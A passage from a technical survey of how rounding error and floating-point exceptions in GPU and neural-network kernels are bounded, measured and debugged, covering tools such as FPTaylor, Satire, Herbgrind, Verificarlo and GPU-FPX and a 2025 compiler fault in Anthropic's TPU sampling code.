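$$|\hat s - s| \le \gamma_n \sum_i |x_i y_i|.$$

For $n = 4096$ in float32, $nu = 2^{-12}$ and $\gamma_n$ is about $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$. In bfloat16, $nu = 16$, so the derivation fails and gives no bound. Better algebra would not help, because the loop's actual error can be large. If every product is 1, the running total stops growing at 256, and the loop returns that instead of 4,096.

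A balanced tree adds neighbouring products in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on. With 4,096 products it has 12 levels, so each product goes through 13 roundings, one from its multiplication and 12 from additions. In bfloat16, $\gamma_{13}$ is about 5.3 percent. For the 4,096 ones, the tree returns the exact answer because every partial sum is a power of 2.

| How the program adds 4,096 products | Most roundings per product | Bound in float32 | Bound in bfloat16 |
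|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 4,096 | $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | none |
| 64 groups of 64, each in a loop, then a loop over the groups | 127 | $7.6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 98% |
| Balanced tree | 13 | $7.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 5.3% |

All three programs compute the same function over the reals, so any guarantee about rounding has to account for the order of operations. In practice, kernels tend to resemble the middle row, since each thread adds up its own share before the threads combine their results. If the order is unknown, as with atomic updates, the bound in the first row still applies, because no order puts a product through more than $n-1$ additions.

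The bound is proportional to $\sum |x_iy_i|$, which can be much larger than the result when positive and negative products cancel. If the absolute values of the products add up to 1,000 but the exact sum is 1, the float32 bound for the simple loop is 0.24, about a quarter of the answer.

### Accumulating in float32

Few kernels add in bfloat16. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, reports that Triton normalization kernels usually load bfloat16 numbers, convert them to float32, add them there and store the result in bfloat16. Float32 can represent the product of two bfloat16 numbers exactly, so only the additions round in float32. With 4,096 terms, the additions contribute an error of at most $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ times the sum of the terms' magnitudes. The final store contributes an error of up to $3.9 \times 10^{-3}$ times the magnitude of the result. Unless the terms cancel, the bound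 for the store is 16 times larger.

Tensor cores, which compute most matrix products, don't always follow the standard model. They may cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest number, so an operation can lose up to $2u$ instead of $u$, always towards zero. Shi assumes that the hardware takes products in blocks of $b$, cuts each one off to line up with the largest, and then cuts off the block's sum. For $K$ products this allows an error of

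$$\left(K + 2\lceil K/b \rceil\right) \cdot 2u$$

relative to the summed magnitudes. Measurements suggested $b = 16$ on one recent GPU and $b = 8$ on an older one, which gives $5.5 \times 10^{-4}$ and $6.1 \times 10^{-4}$ for 4,096 products in float32. Both are more than twice $\gamma_n$. An earlier version of the formula was too optimistic: in a stress test with one large product and many tiny ones, the true error was up to 1.97 times the limit. A bound for tensor cores thus depends on guesses about undocumented hardware.

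Exponentials also need their own error limit. For the fast float32 exponential that Triton uses by default, Shi allows a relative error of $(4 + 2|z|)u$ at input $z$, which is $44u$ at $z = -20$.

### Bounds that grow with the square root of n

$\gamma_n$ covers the case in which every rounding error has its full size and pushes in the same direction. Usually some errors are positive and others negative, and the sum of $n$ such errors typically grows like $\sqrt n$. In 2019, Nicholas Higham and Theo Mary turned this observation into a theorem. If the relative errors $\delta_i$ are independent random variables with mean zero, then for any chosen $\lambda$ the bound

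$$|\hat s - s| \le \left(\exp\!\Big(\lambda\sqrt n\,u + \frac{nu^2}{1-u}\Big) - 1\right)\sum_i |x_iy_i|$$

holds with probability at least $1 - 2n\,e^{-\lambda^2(1-u)^2/2}$. With $n = 4096$ and $\lambda = 7$, the chance of failure is about one in five million. In float32 the factor before the sum is then $2.7 \times 10^{-5}$, nine times smaller than $\gamma_n$. In bfloat16 it is about 5, or 500 percent, so the simple loop still has no useful guarantee.

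But a GPU that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors every time, so the probability doesn't describe repeated runs. The model is plausible when the last digits of the inputs are roughly random. It fails badly for the sum of 4,096 ones in bfloat16, where every addition after the total reaches 256 loses exactly 1.

Later work has weakened the assumptions. Ipsen and Zhou (2019), in *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products*, prove two bounds for errors with mean zero, only one of which requires independence. Shi requires only that each error has mean zero given all the earlier ones. *Beyond atol and rtol* also shows how easily such an analysis can go wrong. Its example multiplies 4,096 ones by $1 + 3 \cdot 2^{-9}$, which bfloat16 rounds up by $2^{-9}$, and adds the results. The same error enters 4,096 times, so the total is off by exactly 8, while an analysis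 that treats the errors as independent gives a bound of only 1.42.

Truncation in tensor cores also violates the mean-zero assumption. *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) includes the actual mean and variance of the rounding error in its bound. It tests the theory with CUDA dot products and sparse matrix products in single and half precision.

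### Interval arithmetic

Hand derivations work well for sums because every term has the same form. For other formulas, the simplest automatic method is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a range that must contain it.

The last step of a softmax with two entries computes $f = x/(x+y)$. In float32, with $x$ and $y$ both between 1 and 2, the denominator lies in $[2, 4]$, so its rounding error is at most $4u$. That error changes the quotient by at most $4u \cdot 2/2^2 = 2u$, to first order. The quotient lies in $[1/4, 1]$, so rounding the division adds at most $u$. The total error is therefore at most $3u$, about $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$, to first order.

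This bound is more than twice as large as necessary. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of $x$ as unrelated numbers, so it lets the quotient reach 1, which would require $x = 2$ in the numerator and $x = 1$ in the denominator, but the quotient always stays within $[1/3, 2/3]$. The overestimate grows with the length of the formula, until the bound is correct but useless. Some tools use affine arithmetic instead, which keeps track of linear relationships, so that $x - x$ gives 0 rather than a range around 0. It still loses the connection between the numerator and denominator of a quotient.

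### The same expression in FPTaylor

*Rigorous Estimation of Floating-Point Round-off Errors with Symbolic Taylor Expansions* (Solovyev, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2015) introduced FPTaylor to avoid such overestimates. FPTaylor keeps the error as a formula and puts in numbers only at the end.

1. Give each operation its own error term. The computed value is
$$\tilde f = \frac{x}{(x+y)(1+\delta_1)}\,(1+\delta_2).$$
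2. Expand in the small quantities $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$:
$$\tilde f - f = \frac{x}{x+y}\,\delta_2 - \frac{x}{x+y}\,\delta_1 + R.$$
The remainder $R$ contains only products such as $\delta_1\delta_2$ and $\delta_1^2$.
3. Since each $\delta$ is at most $u$ in size, the first two terms are at most $2u \cdot x/(x+y)$. Find the maximum of this function over all allowed $x$ and $y$. It is $\tfrac43 u$, at $x = 2$ and $y = 1$.
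4. Bound $R$ crudely. Here it is about $\tfrac43 u^2$, or $5 \times 10^{-15}$.

The result is $7.9 \times 10^{-8}$, less than half the interval bound. Step 3 needs an optimizer that cannot miss the maximum, so trying many values of $x$ and $y$ is not enough. The optimizer cuts the square of possible inputs into smaller and smaller boxes, uses interval arithmetic to bound the function on each, and discards boxes that can't contain the maximum. In a small box, the two occurrences of $x$ can differ only slightly, so interval arithmetic loosens the bound only slightly.

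*Certified Roundoff Error Bounds Using Semidefinite Programming* (2015), which presents the competing tool Real2Float, reports that FPTaylor gave the tightest bounds on 24 of 30 benchmarks.

### Analysers that produce proofs

A bug in an analyser can make its error bound wrong, so several analysers write out a proof that a separate program can check. Gappa uses interval arithmetic and rewriting rules that relate a computed value to the exact one, and produces a proof for Rocq. PRECiSA treats the bound as an optimization problem, somewhat like FPTaylor, and produces proofs for PVS, a proof assistant popular in aerospace. Daisy (Darulova, Izycheva et al., 2018), a framework for analysing and optimizing numerical code, uses interval and affine arithmetic and can write certificates for Rocq and HOL4, another proof assistant. FPTaylor can optionally produce proofs for HOL Light.

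Few developers use these tools. In training slides on mixed precision, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) lists FPTaylor, Daisy, Gappa and PRECiSA, but marks the simpler method of running the code in different precisions and comparing the results as "most used in practice today".

### Herbie looks for a better formula

Herbie (Panchekha et al., 2015) is for programmers who already suspect that a formula rounds badly. For example, in float32, $\sqrt{x+1} - \sqrt{x}$ returns 0 at $x = 10^8$ instead of about 0.00005, because $10^8 + 1$ rounds back to $10^8$.

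Herbie draws random inputs and computes the right answers for them with very high precision. It finds the operation responsible for most of the error, here the subtraction, and applies algebraic identities around it. It also tries series expansions, which replace a function by a few terms that are accurate near some point. Among the candidates, it keeps those with the fewest wrong bits on average, and it may join two of them with a branch if each is better on part of the inputs. For this example, a good answer is

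$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{x+1} + \sqrt{x}},$$

which has no subtraction and returns 0.00005.

Herbie's score is an average over sampled inputs, so it doesn't bound the error on other inputs, and a formula with an excellent average may still be inaccurate on a narrow range. Some suggestions also differ from the original over the reals, because a series expansion is only an approximation. Herbie is better seen as a source of candidates, which a programmer could then pass to an equivalence checker and to a tool like FPTaylor.

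### From dozens of operations to millions

FPTaylor and Gappa were designed for short formulas. *Numerical Fuzz* (Kellison and Hsu, 2024) reports that most tools, including these two, can't handle more than about 50 operations, while Satire's developers put FPTaylor's limit at about 200. Computing one entry of a matrix product with an inner dimension of 4,096 takes 8,191 operations.

Satire, a tool from the University of Utah and its collaborators, closed much of this gap. *Scalable Yet Rigorous Floating-Point Error Analysis* (Das, Briggs and colleagues, 2021) reports tight bounds for formulas with well over 100,000 operations. The current version, described in *Satire* (Tirpankar, Das and Gopalakrishnan, 2025), analyzes an example with about 4 million operations in less than an hour on a desktop computer.

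Satire starts from the same expansion as FPTaylor, which multiplies each intermediate result's rounding error by a derivative that measures how strongly the output depends on that result. In FPTaylor, the work grows with the number of paths from the intermediate results to the output, and a formula that reuses its results can have exponentially many. Satire computes one derivative per result in a single backward pass through the formula, much as neural-network training computes gradients. It also multiplies out and simplifies the error formula before calling the optimizer, so that each variable occurs fewer times. On one physics benchmark, this simplification helped reduce the bound from FPTaylor's $3.45 \times 10^{-5}$ to $5.0 \times 10^{-10}$. Sampled runs found an error of $3.3 \times 10^{-13}$, about 1,500 times smaller than Satire's bound.

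For the longest formulas, Satire can replace a subexpression with a new variable that has a known range and error. This saves a lot of time but, like interval arithmetic, ignores how the subexpression is correlated with other uses of the same inputs.

The figure of 4 million operations is for multiplying two 128 × 128 matrices, which consists of 16,384 separate dot products with 255 operations each. Adding 1,024 numbers one after another was a much harder case for Satire, and took 92 minutes without replacing any subexpressions. Replacing subexpressions reduced the time to 12 to 16 seconds and gave the same bound.

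Order also affected the bounds for the sums, as expected. In double precision, the bound was $2.91 \times 10^{-11}$ for the serial sum and $5.68 \times 10^{-13}$, or 51 times smaller, for a tree over the same numbers. To first order, the error of a sum is at most $u$ times the sizes of all the partial sums added together. The serial sum has 1,023 partial sums that average half the total, while the partial sums at each of the tree's ten levels add up to the total, so the predicted ratio is $(1{,}023/2)/10$, or about 51.

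Satire gets part of its speed by ignoring the remainder $R$. Tirpankar and colleagues defend this by comparing second-order errors with subnormal numbers, which are below $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$ in float32. That comparison looks wrong, because second-order terms have a relative size of about $u^2$, which is $3.6 \times 10^{-15}$ in float32 and $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ in bfloat16. Ignoring $R$ hardly matters in the single and double precision of their experiments, but in bfloat16, after 128 roundings, the first-order part of the bound is 50 percent and the full bound $\gamma_{128}$ is 100 percent. Satire also leaves out subnormal numbers, infinities and NaN. Kellison and Hsu fairly call it "empirically sound", since its bounds held in every published test but the method doesn't quite prove them.

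*Numerical Fuzz* presents an alternative programming language whose type system tracks relative error. A function's type records how much the function magnifies errors in its inputs, and the type checker combines these factors with the rounding error of each operation. Type checking is fast because it needs no optimizer. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) reports tight bounds for much larger programs than existing static analysers could handle. A theorem guarantees the bounds, but only for positive numbers and without accounting for overflow or underflow. Weight matrices have entries of both signs, so the system could not analyse an ordinary matrix product.

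*Probabilistic Floating-Point Round-Off Analysis via Concentration Inequalities* (2026) starts from FPTaylor's expansion but assumes that the inputs follow known probability distributions. Its bound holds with high probability over those inputs but may fail for some, so it gives little assurance about an input that somebody chose on purpose. Higham and Mary's model instead keeps the inputs fixed and treats the rounding errors as random.

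### Loops, branches and cancellation

FPTaylor and Satire analyse programs without loops, so every repetition has to be written out. For a loop with a fixed length, this only produces a long formula. Iterative methods are harder because each round starts with the errors of the one before. Tirpankar and colleagues analysed 20 rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which solves linear equations step by step, on a system with 27 unknowns. In single precision, the estimated limit on the relative error of the factor that sets the next search direction was above 100 percent in every round. With the most sensitive steps in double precision, it was still above 100 percent in 18 of the 20. They describe the mixed-precision errors as acceptable, but a limit above 100 percent doesn't establish whether the factor is positive.

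A branch is a problem when rounding changes which side the program takes. Satire's developers use the example

$$y = \begin{cases} 0.1\,x_1 & \text{if } x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 10,\\ 0.2\,x_2 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with inputs between 0.1 and 5. On either side, the rounding error of $y$ is at most $6 \times 10^{-8}$ in float32. But if $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is within a few millionths of 10, the computed comparison may come out wrong, and then $y$ jumps to the other formula. Satire's limit for this jump is 0.99, more than ten million times the rounding error. It is also too large. On the circle where the comparison can go wrong, the two formulas differ by at most 0.62, and 0.99 is their largest difference anywhere in the input range.

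ReLU has a branch but is continuous, since both sides give 0 at the boundary. Hardshrink jumps from 0 to the threshold, so a correct error bound has to be at least as large as the threshold unless it excludes inputs near the jump.

After cancellation, an absolute error bound can be larger than the result itself, so it gives no useful relative bound. For example, $x - (x+y)$ equals $-y$, but rounding $x+y$ contributes an error of up to $|x+y|\,u$, and subtracting $x$ does not reduce it. At $x = 10^8$ and $y = 1$ in float32, the bound is about 6, while the exact answer is $-1$ and the computed one is 0. When a formula divides by a difference, as in $x/(x-y)$, the bound becomes infinite if the inputs may be equal. FPGuard, an extension of Satire, can find such inputs and exclude them. Normalization kernels divide by the spread of a row of numbers, so a bound that covers every row, including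 almost constant ones, will be very loose for a typical row.

### CUDA, Triton and PTX

No published tool seems to accept CUDA, Triton or PTX code and return a proved rounding bound. The checkers that read PTX treat arithmetic as exact. Browne and colleagues' bit-exact proofs compare a kernel with a float32 specification, and neither Lean nor VerCors computes how far that specification is from the exact result. FPTaylor and Satire take formulas written in their own languages, which have no threads, barriers or shared memory.

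*CIRE* (Tirpankar, Lund and Gopalakrishnan, 2025) computes rounding bounds for basic blocks of LLVM code, which are stretches without branches, and shows how compiler optimizations and changes of precision affect those bounds. NVIDIA's compiler and Triton both produce LLVM code on the way to PTX, so the method might also work for GPU kernels. But the *CIRE* repository describes a tool for C and C++ programs, and a basic block covers one thread between two branches, so it contains only a small part of a sum that a whole thread block computes.

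Shi's tool, numoracle, comes closer to production kernels but does not analyze their code. A tester writes a short reference program, typically 2 to 29 lines, and marks the format the kernel should round to at each step. For a given input, numoracle computes the result in double precision and an error limit for each output element that allows for every order of summation. It then checks the kernel's output against these limits. On 13 Triton operators from three libraries, correct kernels and their harmless variants never exceeded the limits in 33,960 runs on each of two GPUs. The limits caught 116 of 124 deliberately faulty versions, while four fixed tolerances each caught between 59 and 83.

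These limits hold only for the inputs tested, and they describe the annotated reference. If the kernel rounds differently from the annotations, a correct kernel can fail or a faulty one can pass. During development, one annotation gave the wrong format for a product and caused false alarms until Shi corrected it. Comparing the annotations with the kernel's code automatically is future work.

Much of what a static tool would need already exists in separate tools. Volta's symbolic execution turns a kernel into formulas without threads, loops or branches, and the formulas preserve the order of the additions, which is roughly the input Satire takes. A combined tool would need these formulas before any algebraic rearrangement. It would also need the format of every operation, which Volta largely ignores because it treats conversions as exact. Every input tensor would need a range, since a softmax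 over unbounded inputs has no finite error bound in float32. The hardest requirement is a proved error bound for tensor cores and fast exponentials, which so far have only specifications and measurements.

For matrix products, a developer can combine the two kinds of result by hand. If Volta proves two kernels equivalent over the reals, and both add 4,096 products in float32 with ordinary rounding, then each output differs from the same exact value by at most $\gamma_{4096}$ times the summed magnitudes of the products. The two outputs therefore differ by at most $2\gamma_{4096}$, or about $4.9 \times 10^{-4}$, times that sum, whatever order the kernels add in. Somebody still has to read the code to confirm that the sums are in float32, because Volta would also accept a kernel that adds in bfloat16.

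## Measuring rounding error and exceptions while the code runs

Proving an error bound requires a formula, a range for every input and a model of how the hardware rounds. When one of these is missing, a developer can still run the program and check the values it computes. Some tools repeat the calculation in much higher precision, some round at random and compare several runs, and others check the registers of a running kernel for NaN and infinity.

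### Running a second copy in high precision

*Finding Root Causes of Floating Point Error* (Sanchez-Stern, Panchekha and colleagues, 2017) presents Herbgrind, which keeps a more precise copy, called a shadow value, of every floating-point number in a program. When the program adds two numbers, Herbgrind also adds their shadows, by default with 1,000 binary digits. The difference between a number and its shadow is the total rounding error so far.

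This gap doesn't reveal which operation caused the error, because later operations inherit it. Herbgrind therefore computes a local error for each operation. It takes the exact inputs from the shadows, rounds them to the program's format, performs the operation and compares the result with the exact one. Applied to $((10^8 + 1) - 10^8) \times 3$ in float32, the rule works as follows:

| Operation | Program's value | Shadow value | Result from rounded exact inputs | Local error |
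|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^8 + 1$ | $10^8$ | $10^8 + 1$ | $10^8$ | 1 part in $10^8$ |
| subtract $10^8$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | the whole result |
| multiply by 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | none |

Herbgrind flags the subtraction but not the multiplication, which only propagated an error already in its input. It reports a flagged operation only if it affects an output, a branch or a conversion to an integer. It also builds a formula for each flagged operation from the steps that led to it, even if they are spread over several functions and source files. A developer can give that formula to Herbie to search for a more accurate one.

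Herbgrind has to recognize library functions, much as RACER and Dirigo do. Otherwise it reports the inner steps of an exponential routine instead of $e^x - 1$. It also has a special rule for recognizing error corrections. Experts sometimes compute the rounding error of a long sum and subtract it at the end. Over the reals this correction is always 0, so the computed value appears to be entirely error when compared with its shadow.

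Of 86 small benchmark programs, 30 had errors of more than 5 bits. Herbgrind detected 29 of these, and for 25 it produced a formula in which Herbie also found significant error. It also found bugs in two larger programs, and the developers confirmed both. The molecular simulation package GROMACS computed the angle between two planes inaccurately when that angle was almost flat. A controller's loop, which adds 0.2 to a clock until it reaches 10, ran 51 times instead of 50 because fifty rounded additions end slightly below 10.

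The programs ran 574 times slower on average under Herbgrind. Herbgrind also relies on Valgrind, a framework for instrumenting CPU programs, so it can't examine a GPU kernel directly.

### Rounding at random

CADNA, Verificarlo and Verrou run a calculation several times with slightly different rounding. If the runs agree on the first four digits, those digits are probably reliable, and the rest are noise. CADNA changes the rounding direction at random, while Verificarlo can add noise to a result before rounding it. *Numerical Uncertainty in Linear Registration* (2025), which applies Verificarlo to software for aligning brain images, gives the rule for an exact result $z$ with exponent $e_z$:

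$$\mathrm{round}\big(z + 2^{e_z - t}\,\varepsilon\big), \qquad \varepsilon \text{ uniform between } -\tfrac12 \text{ and } \tfrac12.$$

Here $t$ is the number of digits to simulate. For float32 and $t = 23$, the noise is at most half the distance between neighbouring numbers.

Near $10^8$ that distance is 8, so the noise is at most 4. The sum $10^8 + 1$ rounds to $10^8$ in seven runs out of eight on average, and to $10^8 + 8$ otherwise. Subtracting $10^8$ is exact, and Verificarlo's random-rounding mode does not perturb exact operations, as *Comparing Perturbation Models for Evaluating Stability of Neuroimaging Pipelines* (2019) explains. The result is therefore 0 or 8, with no reliable digits.

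Three runs would all return 0 about two thirds of the time, making the result look stable. More runs help, and they can be done in parallel. In a test in *Verificarlo* (2015), 128 runs took about a fifteenth as long on 16 threads as on one. *Confidence Intervals for Stochastic Arithmetic* (2018) gives statistical methods for deciding how much a given number of runs can establish.

Randomly rounded runs have to be compared with the ordinary result, because adding more runs doesn't help when the ordinary program's errors all go the same way. In the loop that adds 4,096 ones in bfloat16, the ordinary total stops growing at 256. With random rounding, once the total reaches 256, each addition sometimes rounds up, and the total grows by exactly 1 on average. Most runs end between about 3,700 and 4,500. A developer who looked only at this spread would conclude that the sum is accurate to about 5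 percent, but the real kernel returns 256 every time.

Random noise can also break correct code. The neuroimaging comparison used only the random-rounding mode on its full set of libraries, because its developers suspected that some of those libraries work correctly only if exact operations stay exact. Verificarlo inserts its noise while LLVM compiles C, C++ or Fortran, so its runs reflect the compiler's optimizations. To use it on a CUDA kernel, a developer would first have to port the arithmetic to the CPU, where the order of the additions may differ.

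### Finding NaN and infinity inside a GPU

When a CPU divides 0 by 0, it sets a status flag and can stop the program. NVIDIA GPUs have no such flag or trap, so the next operation uses the resulting NaN. *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* (Rathnasuriya, Majoju et al., 2025) examined 397 numerical bugs that developers had reported on GitHub. In 45 percent of them, the only symptom was a wrong result.

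FPChecker, an early detector, adds checks while LLVM compiles a kernel, so it can't examine libraries that NVIDIA ships only as machine code. BinFPE works on machine code, using NVBit, NVIDIA's framework for inserting instructions into compiled kernels. BinFPE needs no recompilation, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *New Repo* (2022). But it sends the result of every floating-point instruction to the CPU, which overloads the connection between the GPU and CPU.

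GPU-FPX, which Li, Laguna and colleagues (2023) describe in *Design and Evaluation of GPU-FPX*, does the checking on the GPU:

1. The tool loads before the program's other libraries and intercepts each kernel launch.
2. After every float32 or float64 arithmetic instruction, it inserts a short function that reads the register with the result. If all exponent bits are 1, the value is infinity when the fraction is 0 and NaN otherwise. If all exponent bits are 0 and the fraction isn't, the value is subnormal. For the reciprocal instruction that begins a division, infinity or NaN counts as division by zero.
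3. The threads of a warp pass their findings to one leading thread.
4. The leader consults a table in global memory, which has one entry for each combination of exception, place in the code and number format. The table takes 4 megabytes.
5. If the combination is new, the leader sends one message to the CPU, so the user gets a warning while the program is still running.

A slower second part, the analyser, follows exceptional values from instruction to instruction and reports where each one appears, spreads and disappears. For example, it can report where `fmaxf` in a ReLU kernel turned a NaN into 0. It also covers comparisons. If `a` is NaN, `a < b` is false, and the program takes the other branch without warning. BinFPE misses both cases.

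More than 60 percent of the 151 programs that Li and colleagues tested ran less than 10 times slower with GPU-FPX, compared with 40 percent with BinFPE. On a program that analyses film ratings, BinFPE took six hours and GPU-FPX took 70 minutes. Checking only one in every 256 launches of each kernel cut GPU-FPX's time to five minutes and missed no exceptions. In other tests, checking one launch in 64 missed some of the serious exceptions in three of the 12 programs that had them, but found at least one in each.

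The detector found exceptions in 26 of the 151 programs when they ran on their bundled data. The paper's table lists NaN, infinity or division by zero for 12 of the 26, although the text gives nine at one point. In myocyte, a simulation of heart muscle cells, 149 places in the code produced a NaN. The other 14 programs had only subnormal numbers, which reduce precision but are often harmless. Infinity can be harmless too. Many attention kernels deliberately add $-\infty$ to the scores of masked tokens, since $e^{-\infty} = 0$. The detector would report each such addition, so somebody has to judge whether each finding is a real problem.

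Tests with GPU-FPX also showed the effects of the compiler's fast-math option, which replaces subnormal float32 numbers with 0 and uses less precise division. In the program myocyte, eight subnormal results disappeared and six divisions by zero appeared right after them, because the program divided by numbers that the option had set to 0.

The main gap for neural networks is that GPU-FPX, as published, checks only float32 and float64, so a bfloat16 kernel could overflow unnoticed. Support for float16 is planned. GPU-FPX also gives little help with closed-source libraries. When Li and colleagues traced a NaN to NVIDIA's sparse-matrix library, they had to guess at the cause and try settings until the NaN went away. *FlowFPX* (2024) likewise notes that GPU-FPX can't offer the source-level detail of FloatTracker, a tool for code outside the GPU.

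AMD's GPUs have exception registers and traps, which Miao, Laguna and Rubio-González (2025) use in *FloatGuard*. A kernel can't continue after a trap, so FloatGuard records where the exception occurred, disables trapping there and reruns the program. It repeats this until no new exception occurs, so the slowdown grows with the number of exceptions. FloatGuard found exceptions in 9 of 56 benchmark programs.

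### Same source code, different compiler

Changing the compiler, an optimization flag or the GPU can also change a program's numerical results. In a talk, Laguna (2023) described a fluid simulation that returned 129,941.1 with every listed combination of compiler and flag except IBM's compiler at `-O3`, where it returned 144,174.9, or 11 percent more. The discrepancy took several weeks to debug.

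FLiT, from the University of Utah and Lawrence Livermore, automates this kind of search. It compiles the same tests with many combinations of compilers and flags, runs them and compares the results with those of a trusted build. If a build's results differ, FLiT links some of its files with the remaining files from the trusted build and checks whether the difference persists. If a single file is responsible, FLiT can find it among 1,024 files in ten rounds by halving the number of candidates each time. It then repeats the search for functions within the file.

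Varity, which Laguna published in 2020, generates its own short random programs and inputs, compiles the programs in several ways and looks for disagreement between the results. Researchers later used it to generate more than 600,000 tests in CUDA and HIP, and ran them on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs at the same optimization level. They found subtle differences, some of which came from the two companies' math libraries. They also looked for differences introduced by AMD's automatic translator from CUDA to HIP.

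FloatGuard found exceptions in 498 of the 500 Varity programs that Miao and colleagues tested. This is weak evidence of how often ordinary kernels go wrong, because Varity's programs are deliberately extreme, with constants such as $1.5 \times 10^{-42}$, and these 500 were already known to give inconsistent results. Their comparison of real programs is more informative. Four of their benchmarks behaved differently in CUDA and HIP. In a ray tracer, a function that limits numbers to the range from 0 to 1 caused the difference, which slightly changed the colour. Options for fast arithmetic reduced the number of exceptions in the 56 benchmarks by 37 percent, but some programs got different exceptions or more of them.

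These comparisons show that two builds disagree without showing which is right. Both may be far from the exact answer.

### A missing token at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, a compiler fault degraded the output of Anthropic's deployed Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the fault along with a routing error and a misconfigured server. The three problems overlapped, which made each harder to find. Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, and the compiler fault affected only the TPUs.

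To write text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the server then draws one at random. Before drawing, Anthropic's servers keep only the most probable tokens, enough for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.99. The probabilities are spread over many chips, so finding the largest ones takes a distributed sort.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was 0, the setting at which a model should always choose that token. Engineers added a workaround. The bug occurred because two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token used different precision and sometimes disagreed. The model computed probabilities in bfloat16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in float32, and an XLA flag that is on by default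 lets the compiler convert some operations to float32 for speed.

As a simplified example, suppose the most likely token has probability 0.3015 in float32. Bfloat16 numbers between 0.25 and 0.5 are about 0.002 apart, so 0.3015 rounds to 0.3008. If one operation computes the maximum in float32 and another keeps only tokens whose bfloat16 probability is at least that large, the most likely token is dropped because $0.3008 < 0.3015$.

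In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August), Anthropic deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that fixed this mismatch. The rewrite also removed the workaround, because the cause seemed to be gone, but the workaround had been hiding another fault. To find the most probable tokens quickly, the servers used an approximate top-k operation from XLA. Its errors should affect only the least probable tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled operation returned completely wrong results.

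The fault was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. It depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same code returned correct results on a CPU. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could inspect.

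Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change on 4 September. It rolled back the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports that matched the fault, and later for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had not reproduced the fault in that model. The company then switched to exact top-k and moved some further operations to float32, accepting a small loss of speed.

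#### Which check could have caught it

A checker that works over the reals, such as Volta or TensorRight, can't detect the mismatch between bfloat16 and float32, because in its model both operations receive the same probability, so their results agree. A useful check would have to track the format of every operation in the compiled program, as Alive2 does for short functions.

It would also need to settle whether the extra precision allowed by the XLA flag is acceptable. If the specification requires bfloat16 throughout, the checker should reject the compiled program. If the specification permits extra precision, the compiler is correct and the bug is in the sampling code that relied on equal precision. The checker then has to prove that the code keeps the most probable token under every mixture of formats the compiler may choose. The MLIR checker's description of floating-point arithmetic,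 which allows several results for one operation, would be a natural starting point.

Rounding doesn't explain the faulty top-k's completely wrong result, so a checker using exact arithmetic might have exposed the bug if it had read the compiled TPU code at a failing batch size. The PTX checkers can't read that code, and they reject top-k kernels anyway. An approximate top-k also has no exact reference, because it may legitimately differ from exact top-k among improbable tokens. But it would have been enough here to require that the output always contain the most probable token. A test comparing the output with exact top-k would have failed if somebody had run it on a TPU with a failing batch size.

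### What a run covers

The results from every tool in this section apply only to the run it monitored. GPU-FPX, for example, records the overflow in the textbook softmax only if some input is large enough to cause it. Results also depend on the hardware. Li and colleagues found that the compiler expands a division differently for two generations of NVIDIA GPU, and that the two versions raise different numbers of exceptions. Finally, the tools change the program they observe by inserting instructions or replacing operations, so they may hide a fault like the one in top-k, which came and went with debugging tools.

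Checking code while it runs can find errors only on the inputs tested, and better inputs reduce this problem without removing it. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (2026) describes a fuzzer, a program that keeps changing a test's inputs to reach new parts of the code, and suggests running BinFPE or GPU-FPX inside it. Rathnasuriya and colleagues built GPU-NBDetect, which generates inputs using seven mutation rules and can compare results with a CPU version of the same function. It reported 226 bugs in 186 mathematical functions, and developers have confirmed 60 of those bugs.

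In return, these tools work on code for which no proof is available. GROMACS has about 64,000 lines, far more code than the short formulas FPTaylor can analyse. GPU-FPX can run on closed libraries and on kernels whose branches depend on the data, which the PTX checkers reject. Any NaN it finds occurred on a real GPU, so the finding doesn't depend on a model of tensor cores or exponentials.

A run can also supply the input ranges that tools like FPTaylor need to prove a bound on rounding error. Herbgrind, for example, records the range of inputs that reached each flagged formula. A bound computed from that range holds for every input in it, including those that never occurred in the run, but not for later inputs outside it.

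## What must be trusted besides the proof

Runtime tools examine the program that runs, whereas a proof concerns a model of it. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to apply to the running code. For example, one of the kernels that Volta proved correct is FlashAttention-2 on tensor cores. An engineer wrote the kernel in CUDA, and NVIDIA's compiler turned it into 2,048 lines of PTX. Volta derived formulas from the PTX and proved them equal to the formulas of a plain attention kernel. NVIDIA's assembler, ptxas, then translates the PTX into machine code, which Volta never reads, so ptxas is part of the trusted base.

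### The reference and the declarations

A mistake in the reference goes unnoticed only if the kernel shares it, because otherwise the checker finds a difference and somebody investigates. A shared mistake is most likely when one person or one language model wrote both. A simple reference is easier to check. Driscoll and colleagues use an attention kernel that runs on one thread without barriers, so a reader can compare it with the textbook formula.

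Users must also tell the checker which tensors are inputs, what other memory contains at the start and which outputs to compare. In RACER, they do this in a short Python class, which Vu and Tan call a checking instance. The class declares the tensors, lists each program's launches and names the outputs.

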